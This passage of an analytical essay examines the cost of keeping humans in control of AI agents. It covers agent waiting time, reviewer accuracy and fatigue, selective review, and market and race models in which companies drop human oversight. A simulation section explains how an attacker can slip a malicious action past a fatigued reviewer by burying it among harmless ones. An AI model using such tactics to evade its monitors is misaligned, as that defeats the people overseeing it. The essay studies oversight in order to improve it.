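| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude stopped about six times as often for a choice, information or clarification as for approval, so a company that gave its agents blanket permission would still have to deal with most of the stops. However, Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, and a sample of completed turns may miss permission prompts that pause an action partway through.

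### Six agent hours for every employee hour

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own staff published in October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report that by August Anthropic's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the agents produce.

The ratio depends on some unusual ways of counting. Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the methods, explains that the figure covers only sessions that an employee runs directly. The figure includes the hours of all subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do parts of a job, so a session with ten subagents running for an hour counts as about ten hours. Wilmers and colleagues assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week, so six to one means about 240 agent hours per employee per week.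 Dominguez's *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026) reports a ratio of 19 to one, or 760 hours, in the research departments.

Park's summary and Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) both report that the count leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes, but neither explains whether it includes shorter waits as running time. If it does, and agents spent 80 percent of the counted hours waiting, they did only 1.2 hours of work for each employee hour.

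The 80 percent comes from the same study, and press accounts describe it in two ways. In the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions. The article's summary line instead attributes 80 percent of session *delays* to this waiting. Under the second description, if delays of all kinds took up half of a session, agents would wait for people 40 percent of the time, and removing those waits would make the session 1.7 times as fast, rather than 5 times.

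The elapsed-time version has much better support. Park, Dominguez and a Chinese article, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, all give the figure as a share of session time. The Chinese article adds that the agents were waiting for instructions, for confirmation of a result or for the next step. The 80 percent therefore combines all the kinds of stop in the tax example, and nobody has published a figure for time spent waiting for permission alone.

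Employees also spent more of their sessions managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". This includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in the fall of 2025 to 22 percent in the spring of 2026. A program produced these estimates by sorting 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Chance could produce a difference of about three percentage points in a sample of that size, but not twelve. Sorting errors could have a larger effect.

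These figures are shares of sessions, not working hours, and only part of meta-work is oversight. An employee who writes clearer instructions may be making the agents faster rather than safer. Some of the effort also goes into problems that better agents would not cause. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights an engineer's complaint that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone, as children might with an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. The engineer has to check each request to see how serious it is.

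### What idle time costs

A language model uses computing power only while it reads and generates text, so an agent waiting for a reply costs almost nothing, far less than an idle employee. Hochstein observes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Waiting reduces performance only if it delays something people need or keeps them from getting more done.

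Nights may account for some of the idle time. Suppose an agent works for 4.8 hours of an eight-hour day, and the employee leaves the session open until the next morning. The agent is idle for 80 percent of the 24 hours but only 40 percent of the working day. Excluding waits of more than 30 minutes would remove the nights, but it is unclear whether Wilmers and colleagues did this when calculating their 80 percent figure.

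The idle share also depends on how many sessions a person opens. Suppose each agent works for 5 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the person's attention:

| Open sessions | Time each agent is idle | Agent work done per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 50% | 60 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 60 minutes |

With two sessions, the person answers one agent while the other works, so output doubles. In the terms used for robotaxis, the fan-out is 2. Opening three more sessions adds no output, because the person can still give only 12 answers an hour, so the agents queue. An employee with five sessions could close three and get as much done, while the agents' idle time would fall from 80 to 50 percent.

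An agent can also spend the same 80 percent of its time waiting because the person is busy elsewhere. Suppose the person needs only a minute to answer, but each agent works for 5 minutes and then waits 20. A single session does 12 minutes of agent work an hour. Five parallel sessions do 60, as much as one agent that never waited, and take only 12 minutes of the person's time. Parallel sessions recover all the lost output in this case, but each task still takes as long to finish as it would in a single session.

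If five agents never had to wait for answers, they could do 300 minutes of work an hour in either case, but without those answers they would sometimes build the wrong thing. If half of all unsupervised sessions, including repeats, had to start over, each task would take two attempts on average, and the fivefold gain in speed would shrink to 2.5-fold.

Output at Anthropic rose sharply despite the waiting. Dominguez reports that engineers submitted 5.1 times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. Because the company was also growing fast, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that output jumped after adoption. They also compared code that the same person wrote by hand and with an agent, in the same month and part of the software. Engineers later deleted or reversed both kinds at similar rates.

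That is reassuring about quality, though engineers do not reverse bad changes that nobody has noticed. Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code is not necessarily better code, and that engineers did not adopt the agents at random. The comparison also shows what people gain from using agents, so it does not measure how much performance is lost by keeping humans in control.

Anthropic is also a single, unusual company that sells the product it studied. It has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, as Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes about an earlier study. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) looks beyond Anthropic, with 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing jobs around it. The interviews make it more plausible that other companies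 will see similar changes, but they cannot establish how long those companies' agents wait for people.

### The time it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein and Dominguez give the results by department:

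| Department | Weekly reading per employee | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week would get through about 600,000 of the roughly 6.4 million words of output, or about 9 percent. To keep up, the engineer would have to read about 2,650 words a minute.

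The load is lighter outside Anthropic but still considerable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude wrote 2,400 words per turn on average. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take close to 40 minutes per session.

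Nobody needs to read everything a coding agent writes, because much of it is commands, notes and abandoned attempts, and tests can check some of the rest. But the estimate's 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose. Reviewers read more slowly when they have to work out what code will do, so the part that does need reading may take longer than the estimate implies.

The value of reviewing 9 percent of the output depends on how reviewers choose it. If they picked passages at random, they would come across about 9 percent of the mistakes. Suppose instead that half of the serious mistakes were in the 5 percent of the output that affects payments, passwords or customer data. Reading that part would take 21 hours a week and cover half of the serious mistakes, though reviewers might not notice them. By this estimate, reviewers can't check everything, but they could check what matters most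 if someone can identify it in advance.

### Amdahl's law

Branwen's argument that people become a bottleneck can be stated exactly. If people still do a share *h* of the original work and a machine does the rest *k* times as fast, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Here *h* is a fraction of the work, whereas in the earlier robot arm example it was a number of seconds. Suppose a job takes a developer ten hours, including one spent deciding what to build and checking the result. If an agent takes over the other nine, *h* is 0.1. The last column below shows how much faster the job would go if the agent also did the developer's part, equally well and *k* times as fast.

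| Human share (*h*) | Agent's speed-up (*k*) | Time for the job | Overall speed-up | Further gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 114 minutes | 5.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 100 | 65 minutes | 9.2 times | 10.9 times |
| 1% | 100 | 12 minutes | 50 times | 2.0 times |

With *h* at 10 percent, making the agent ten times as fast raises the overall speed-up only from 5.3 to 9.2, and no agent can raise it above 10. Meanwhile, the gain from removing the person grows from 1.9 to 10.9 times. This supports the premise that the performance cost of control rises with capability, as long as *h* stays the same. If *h* falls to 1 percent, the gain from removing the person drops back to about 2 times. To keep that gain from growing, people have to reduce their share of the work about as fast as the agents speed up.

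The law also suggests that the 80 percent could result from agents becoming faster. In the table, the developer's hour takes up 53 percent of the total time when *k* is 10 and 92 percent when it is 100, so the share of a session that agents spend waiting can grow even if their users respond as quickly as ever.

Running jobs in parallel helps up to a point. Without an agent, the developer finishes four of these jobs in a 40-hour week. With an agent, doing one job at a time, the developer finishes 21 when *k* is 10 and 37 when it is 100. If agents work on several jobs at once, the developer can spend every hour on the human part and finish 40 in either case. Parallel sessions therefore nearly double output with the slower agents but add only 9 percent with the faster ones. The only ways to get past 40 jobs a week are to hire more people or reduce *h*.

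The human share includes every task that people don't hand to an agent. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) makes this point about records from seven technical staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The records leave out tasks that people did without AI, so the time saved on the recorded tasks probably overstates the total benefit. If an agent made half of someone's work ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work overall would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

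Human work is also not interchangeable with the agent's. Peter McCrory, an economist on the workforce study, told Axios in January 2026 that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks people gave it, which made human oversight and direction "that much more valuable". Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the last column of the table still applies only to work the agent can do as well as the person.

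### How the human share is falling

People have already handed over most of the detailed decisions. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic used a program to list the meaningful decisions in each one and attribute them to Claude or the user. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. In practice, this is supervisory control, even when the software asks for permission along the way.

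Permission prompts are the easiest part to reduce. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. At 5 seconds per approval, a hundred actions would take more than 8 minutes of attention. Users can switch to automatic approval, and Anthropic found in its February study that they do so more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40 percent.

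The same experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude in only 32 percent of the interruptions it sampled. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because users had got what they needed. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they supplied context or corrected Claude in about 3 percent of turns.

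Anthropic's figures suggest a company could remove most approvals and keep the important ones. Claude classified 0.8 percent of the actions taken by agents built on Anthropic's models as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who approved only those would see one action in 125. However, a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it, and the agent or another program has to recognize irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

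Agents can also work longer without anyone stepping in. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code, those longer than 99.9 percent of all turns, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, which Anthropic attributes partly to the many new users, who tend to give Claude less freedom.

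Data from Anthropic's own staff are consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. By May 2026 it succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest engineering tasks, up from about 26 percent six months earlier, according to *The State of AI*. Success rates don't measure speed, so these figures don't show whether the human share fell as fast as the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists oversight of agents' actions among three things the company will report on, and those reports may eventually give a better answer.

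The State of AI also describes a case from April 2026 in which an engineer set Claude to work on a stubborn class of software errors. Claude made more than 800 fixes on its own, cutting the error rate by a factor of a thousand. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. If someone had spent five minutes approving each fix, the approvals would have taken about 67 hours, less than 1 percent of four years' work. Even with this review, the job could have gone more than 100 times as fast as by hand, although the review might then have taken up most of the time.

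Claude Code, however, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so people who give their agents more ambitious work may find that some of the questions they had eliminated return. Users who know the subject also get better results. Sessions with apparent novices led to verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate knowledge, even when Anthropic compared similar tasks. The best way to lower *h* is therefore to remove routine human work and keep the work that supplies this knowledge.

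Automated review is meant to reduce the number of requests people must answer. Generally, a program or another model checks an agent's actions, approves the routine ones and refers the rest to a person. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani calls the most advanced version "management by exception", in which agents work through a queue of tasks and people step in only when something fails. Anthropic employees have built some of their own automated review, including an agent that sorts requests from other agents by importance.

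This resembles the limits that brokers must apply to every order. A broker's system can compare an order with a maximum in dollars, but no single number determines whether a change to a program is safe, so an automated reviewer has to make a judgment. It may overlook the same things as the agent it is checking. The comparison should include any errors it lets through that a person would have caught, like the broken glasses in the first example.

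Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its production software, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*, which suggests that reviewing such work may become harder than producing it. Fewer people may also learn how to review it. Anthropic found in an earlier study that some employees worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. Junior employees' share of the company's technical hires has since dropped from 27 to 9 percent, and Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones.

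## Experiments in which people correct a capable machine

A reviewer who delays an agent may still be worth having if the finished work is better. Whether it is better depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the reviewer fixes and how many of its correct answers the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

### The break-even point

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A reviewer checks every answer and fixes 60 percent of the 50 mistakes, which adds 30 correct answers. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct answers, 19 are lost, and accuracy rises from 95 to 96.1 percent. If the reviewer wrongly changes 4 percent, 38 are lost, and accuracy falls to 94.2 percent.

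In general, let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Review then changes accuracy by

*c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*

and breaks even when *w* = *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

| Machine's accuracy | Break-even *w* if the reviewer fixes 40% of errors | Break-even *w* if the reviewer fixes 60% of errors |
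|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 15% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

A reviewer who fixes 60 percent of a machine's errors and overrules 2 percent of its correct answers improves the results if the machine is right 95 percent of the time. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 97.6 percent. The reviewer makes the results worse once the machine's accuracy exceeds 96.8 percent. A person whose skill stays the same can therefore become a handicap as the machine improves, which Branwen says happened in chess.

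Reviewers can improve on a machine's accuracy if they are right more often than the machine in the cases where they overrule it, even if they are less accurate overall. Someone who would get 85 percent of the answers right alone can improve on a machine that gets 95 percent right by overruling it only in the few cases where they are more likely to be right. If they always insisted on their own answer, accuracy would fall to 85 percent.

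Some theoretical work leaves out the possibility that a reviewer will overrule an AI that is right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) assumes that the final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the person misses the error, so in its model review can never lower accuracy. Experiments are needed to measure how far real reviewers depart from this assumption.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

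The best-known summary, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations beat the better of the two when that was the person and fell short when it was the AI, as the break-even formula predicts.

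Most of those AI systems were older programs that predicted or classified. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, this time by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result falls at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

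The shortfall is not an estimate of the cost of control, because the better performer is sometimes the person. It is also somewhat exaggerated, because the analysis compares the combination with whichever of the two scored higher. Even if a person and a machine are equally good, one will score higher by luck.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 percent, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most studies of shared autonomy lack that comparison too. The experiments also differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so few of the results probably involve the newest models.

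Combinations of a person and an AI did better, relative to the stronger of the two working alone, when each handled different parts of a task. This suggests that dividing the work is a better use of people than having them check everything. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

### People who check an agent's work

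Reviewing an agent is harder than judging a single prediction, because the mistake may lie in any of dozens of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could watch it, edit its plan or take over the browser. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 still ended with a wrong result.

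One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate instead. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Others saw something odd but decided not to look into it. One remarked that the agent was not on the official website, but trusted it anyway.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent.

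Most of the misses occurred even though participants had made an effort to check the agent's work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. They recognized the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more in other ways.

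Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in place. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

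If reviewers fixed 39 percent of the errors of an agent that was right 95 percent of the time, spoiling 1 in 48 of its correct programs would cancel the gain. But the 39 percent may not carry over to real work. The agent in the experiment failed in two-thirds of the tasks, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a good agent. But nothing important depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if it had. The share of errors fixed also ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks.

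### Why review weakens as machines improve

Branwen's point that overseers lose their skill goes back to at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same now applies to people who oversee AI agents. They cite studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and a poorer ability to spot abnormalities.

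*The Institutional Window* (2026) turns the irony into a formula. Suppose people gain skill when they work through a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose it when they let the AI decide. To keep their skill from declining, they must work actively on at least this share of cases:

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is the skill gained from one failure and *γ* is the skill lost in one passive case. If one failure adds twice as much skill as one passive case removes, the share of cases needed for practice is 71 percent at a 20 percent failure rate, 91 percent at 5 percent and 98 percent at 1 percent. The paper's own estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten, so the AI saves very little work. The result depends on the assumption that people learn less from checking a correct answer than from diagnosing a failure. If both taught equally well, a better AI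 would not require more practice.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that motivating people to stay vigilant becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80 percent of errors, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the AI errs 5 percent of the time, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 4 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $25. If the AI errs once in 1,000 answers, the bonus must be at least $1,250. The employer pays it for nearly every answer, since most would have been right without the check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

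Employers could plant known errors among the machine's answers and reward reviewers for finding them, which would keep errors common enough to be worth looking for. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that were larger in cases where human judgment should add the most. The bonuses improved the joint results of people and machine, but they also increased mental effort, and people completed fewer tasks.

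Reviewers who receive too many requests may also stop reading them, a problem developers call approval fatigue. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulated reviewer rather than real people and finds that safety rises and then falls as a guard program refers more of an agent's actions to the reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, to a minimum of 20 percent.

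With a capacity of 25 requests, the best policy refers 64 percent of actions and lets 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when everything is referred. With a capacity of 50, the best policy refers 72 percent of actions and lets 22 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 percent when everything is referred. These percentages are high because Turan chose difficult actions. The rise and fall follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and the simulated reviewer never recovers. A break or a second reviewer would move the peak.

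The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. If a guard refers 88 percent of routine actions, an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones gets it approved 40 percent of the time. If the guard refers only 26 percent, the attack fails until the attacker sends about 100 harmless actions.

The little evidence from observed people is mixed. Participants in the Python experiment fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Six tasks may be too few to tire anyone, and the improvement suggests that feedback can outweigh any fatigue. But the participants' alertness may have been short-lived. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. Dissanayake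 and colleagues call the 1-in-11 figure suggestive because only six people contributed to it.

### Giving reviewers better evidence

A reviewer who knows where to look can often find an agent's mistake in the record of its work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An AI model labeled the runs, so the percentages depend on its judgment. If the percentages are roughly right, a tool that pointed out such contradictions would often have something to show a person.

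The way a tool presents evidence affects how many of an agent's errors people catch. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's finished work. People spotted 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the list took longer to use. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan without showing whether each step worked.

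The third study built the list into a new interface and compared it with the original, using answers from GPT-5. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, or 2 more correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, but rejected 2 of 24 correct answers with the old one and none with the new one. The new interface also cut the average time to catch a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, up from 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one.

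If a machine is right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer catches 13 of 24 errors, review stops improving accuracy once the reviewer replaces about 2.9 percent of correct answers with wrong ones. With the old interface, people rejected 8.3 percent of correct answers, so review would lower accuracy if they replaced each of those with a wrong one. With the new interface they rejected none, so review would raise accuracy. The study is far too small to settle this, since a true rejection rate above 10 percent could still produce no rejections in 24 correct answers. But it suggests that a better interface can help by preventing needless corrections, even if people catch no more errors.

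### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

People can also skip reviewing answers that are probably right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review this saves on 750 audits of patient records. In a typical audit, an agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, gives a verdict and states its confidence. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues set the threshold for each of 16 systems using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

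Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, GPT-5.4 at 72.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5. To meet a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2 percent of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent, because Sonnet 5 was better at identifying its doubtful verdicts. Judging by these figures, it was right in about 84 percent of the cases it kept, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4. With referrals, both systems were well above the target because the method builds in a safety margin. Sonnet 5 reached 85.6 percent and GPT-5.4 reached 82.8.

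Selective review works poorly if the machine's confidence carries little information. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence levels, and it could meet the target only by referring every case.

No clinician reviewed the referred cases, however, so READY measures how well agents can direct human attention but not what people would do with the cases they receive. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of the cases right. GPT-5.4's threshold would no longer meet the target if reviewers got fewer than 80.5 percent right, and Sonnet 5's would no longer meet it below 67.7 percent. Real reviewers could easily do worse than 90 percent, because they would get the hardest cases and might see the machine's wrong verdict first. In a 2023 experiment cited in *The Institutional Window*, inexperienced readers of medical images gave the correct rating 79.7 percent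 of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

Selective review saves reviewers' attention but may make them lose skill faster, because they see fewer cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers and employers to share responsibility for preventing this. Developers would add pauses at important decisions and interfaces that help a returning reviewer understand what the agent has been doing. Employers would rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue, and reserve some work for them to keep up their expertise.

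The paper argues for these measures but does not test them. Each also lowers output, since a pause slows the agent and people produce less in an hour of practice without AI than in an hour with it. Employers would have to weigh that lost output against every error that skilled reviewers catch, including errors years later.

The Wharton summary suggests designing the AI to be predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. People would then know which tasks to check, and they would keep practicing the ones the AI does badly. This fits the finding that people and AI do better together when they divide the work, but it may mean choosing a system with lower average accuracy. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that a more capable AI may not improve joint results if workers misjudge its ability and misdirect their effort.

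### Rare disasters

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, so it can make a valuable reviewer look useless. Suppose a machine gives 10,000 answers, of which 9,500 are right, 495 contain ordinary errors and 5 would cause disasters. A reviewer fixes 40 percent of both kinds of error but overrules 3 percent of the correct answers. This prevents 2 disasters and 198 ordinary errors but adds 285 ordinary errors, so accuracy falls from 95 to 94.2 percent. The reviewer is still worth keeping if a disaster is at least as bad as 44 ordinary errors, because preventing 2 disasters then outweighs the net increase of 87 ordinary errors.

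Many disasters are far worse than that. Turan's guard is set to treat letting a catastrophic action through as 50 times as bad as stopping a safe one. That ratio would barely justify this reviewer if a needless correction were as bad as an ordinary error. Turan chose the ratio for the simulation, and an organization that handles payments or medical records might choose a much higher one. READY lets organizations set a separate limit on severe losses, so a policy cannot qualify on average reliability alone.

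Experiments reveal little about how well people catch disasters, because disasters are rare. If 5 in 10,000 answers are disastrous, researchers would have to watch people review about 6,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. They can plant disasters to get more data, but frequent disasters would probably make reviewers more alert than usual. The reviewer in the example might catch fewer than 40 percent of real disasters because they are so rare, or more than 40 percent because they look so alarming.

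Selecting cases by what is at stake, as well as by the machine's confidence, would improve the reviewer's results. Suppose a program picks out the 100 most dangerous answers, consisting of all 5 potential disasters and 95 correct answers. At the same rates as before, the reviewer prevents 2 disasters and spoils about 3 correct answers, which is worthwhile if a disaster is at least one and a half times as bad as an ordinary error. The reviewer also sees a potential disaster once in every 20 cases instead of once in every 2,000, which makes it easier to stay alert. But any disaster the program misses goes ahead unreviewed.

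## When competitors keep or drop human control

A reviewer who prevents rare disasters benefits everyone the disasters would hurt, but the company that pays the reviewer may bear only part of that harm. It may also be losing customers to faster rivals. The company can therefore have good commercial reasons to drop human review even when it is worth keeping for society as a whole.

### The break-even condition

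Suppose a company would gain *G* a year by dropping human control, counting both extra output and saved wages. Doing so also raises the yearly chance of a large loss *L* by Δ*p*, and the company itself would bear a share *q* of that loss. It profits from dropping control if

*G* > *q* × Δ*p* × *L*

Suppose human control costs a company 20 units a year, and dropping it raises the annual chance of a 10,000-unit loss from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The added expected loss is 0.004 × 10,000 = 40 units a year. If the company bears all of that loss, dropping control leaves it 20 units worse off, so it keeps control. If it bears only a quarter, it saves 20 units and expects to lose 10, so it drops control and leaves other people with the remaining 30 units of expected loss. The company gains from dropping control whenever it bears less than half of the loss.

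A company can bear a small share of the loss it causes without evading any law. If it is worth 2,500 units, it cannot pay for a 10,000-unit loss, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even a company worth that much could pay for only a small part of such a catastrophe.

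Experience is also a poor guide to rare losses. In the example, a company that dropped control would have a 95 percent chance of going ten years without the loss, compared with 99 percent if it had kept control. Its managers could easily conclude that the control had been useless.

Rivalry can lead even fully liable companies to drop control. Suppose companies A and B each bear their own losses in full, and a company that drops control alone takes 25 units of business from the other. Compared with both keeping control, A's yearly result is:

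| | B keeps control | B drops control |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 0 | −25 |
| A drops control | +5 | −20 |

A does 5 units better by dropping human control, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both drop it and end up 20 units worse off than if they had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that forced both to keep control would help both, much as a market-wide trading halt means that no firm has to stop trading alone.

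The result depends on how customers behave. If fewer than 20 units of business were at stake, neither company would drop human control. If customers avoided a company that had dropped it, competition would favor keeping people in charge.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme competition, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only the winner matters. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

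A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill counts for much more than skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, teams know nobody's capability, including their own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

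*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, safety is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

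| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
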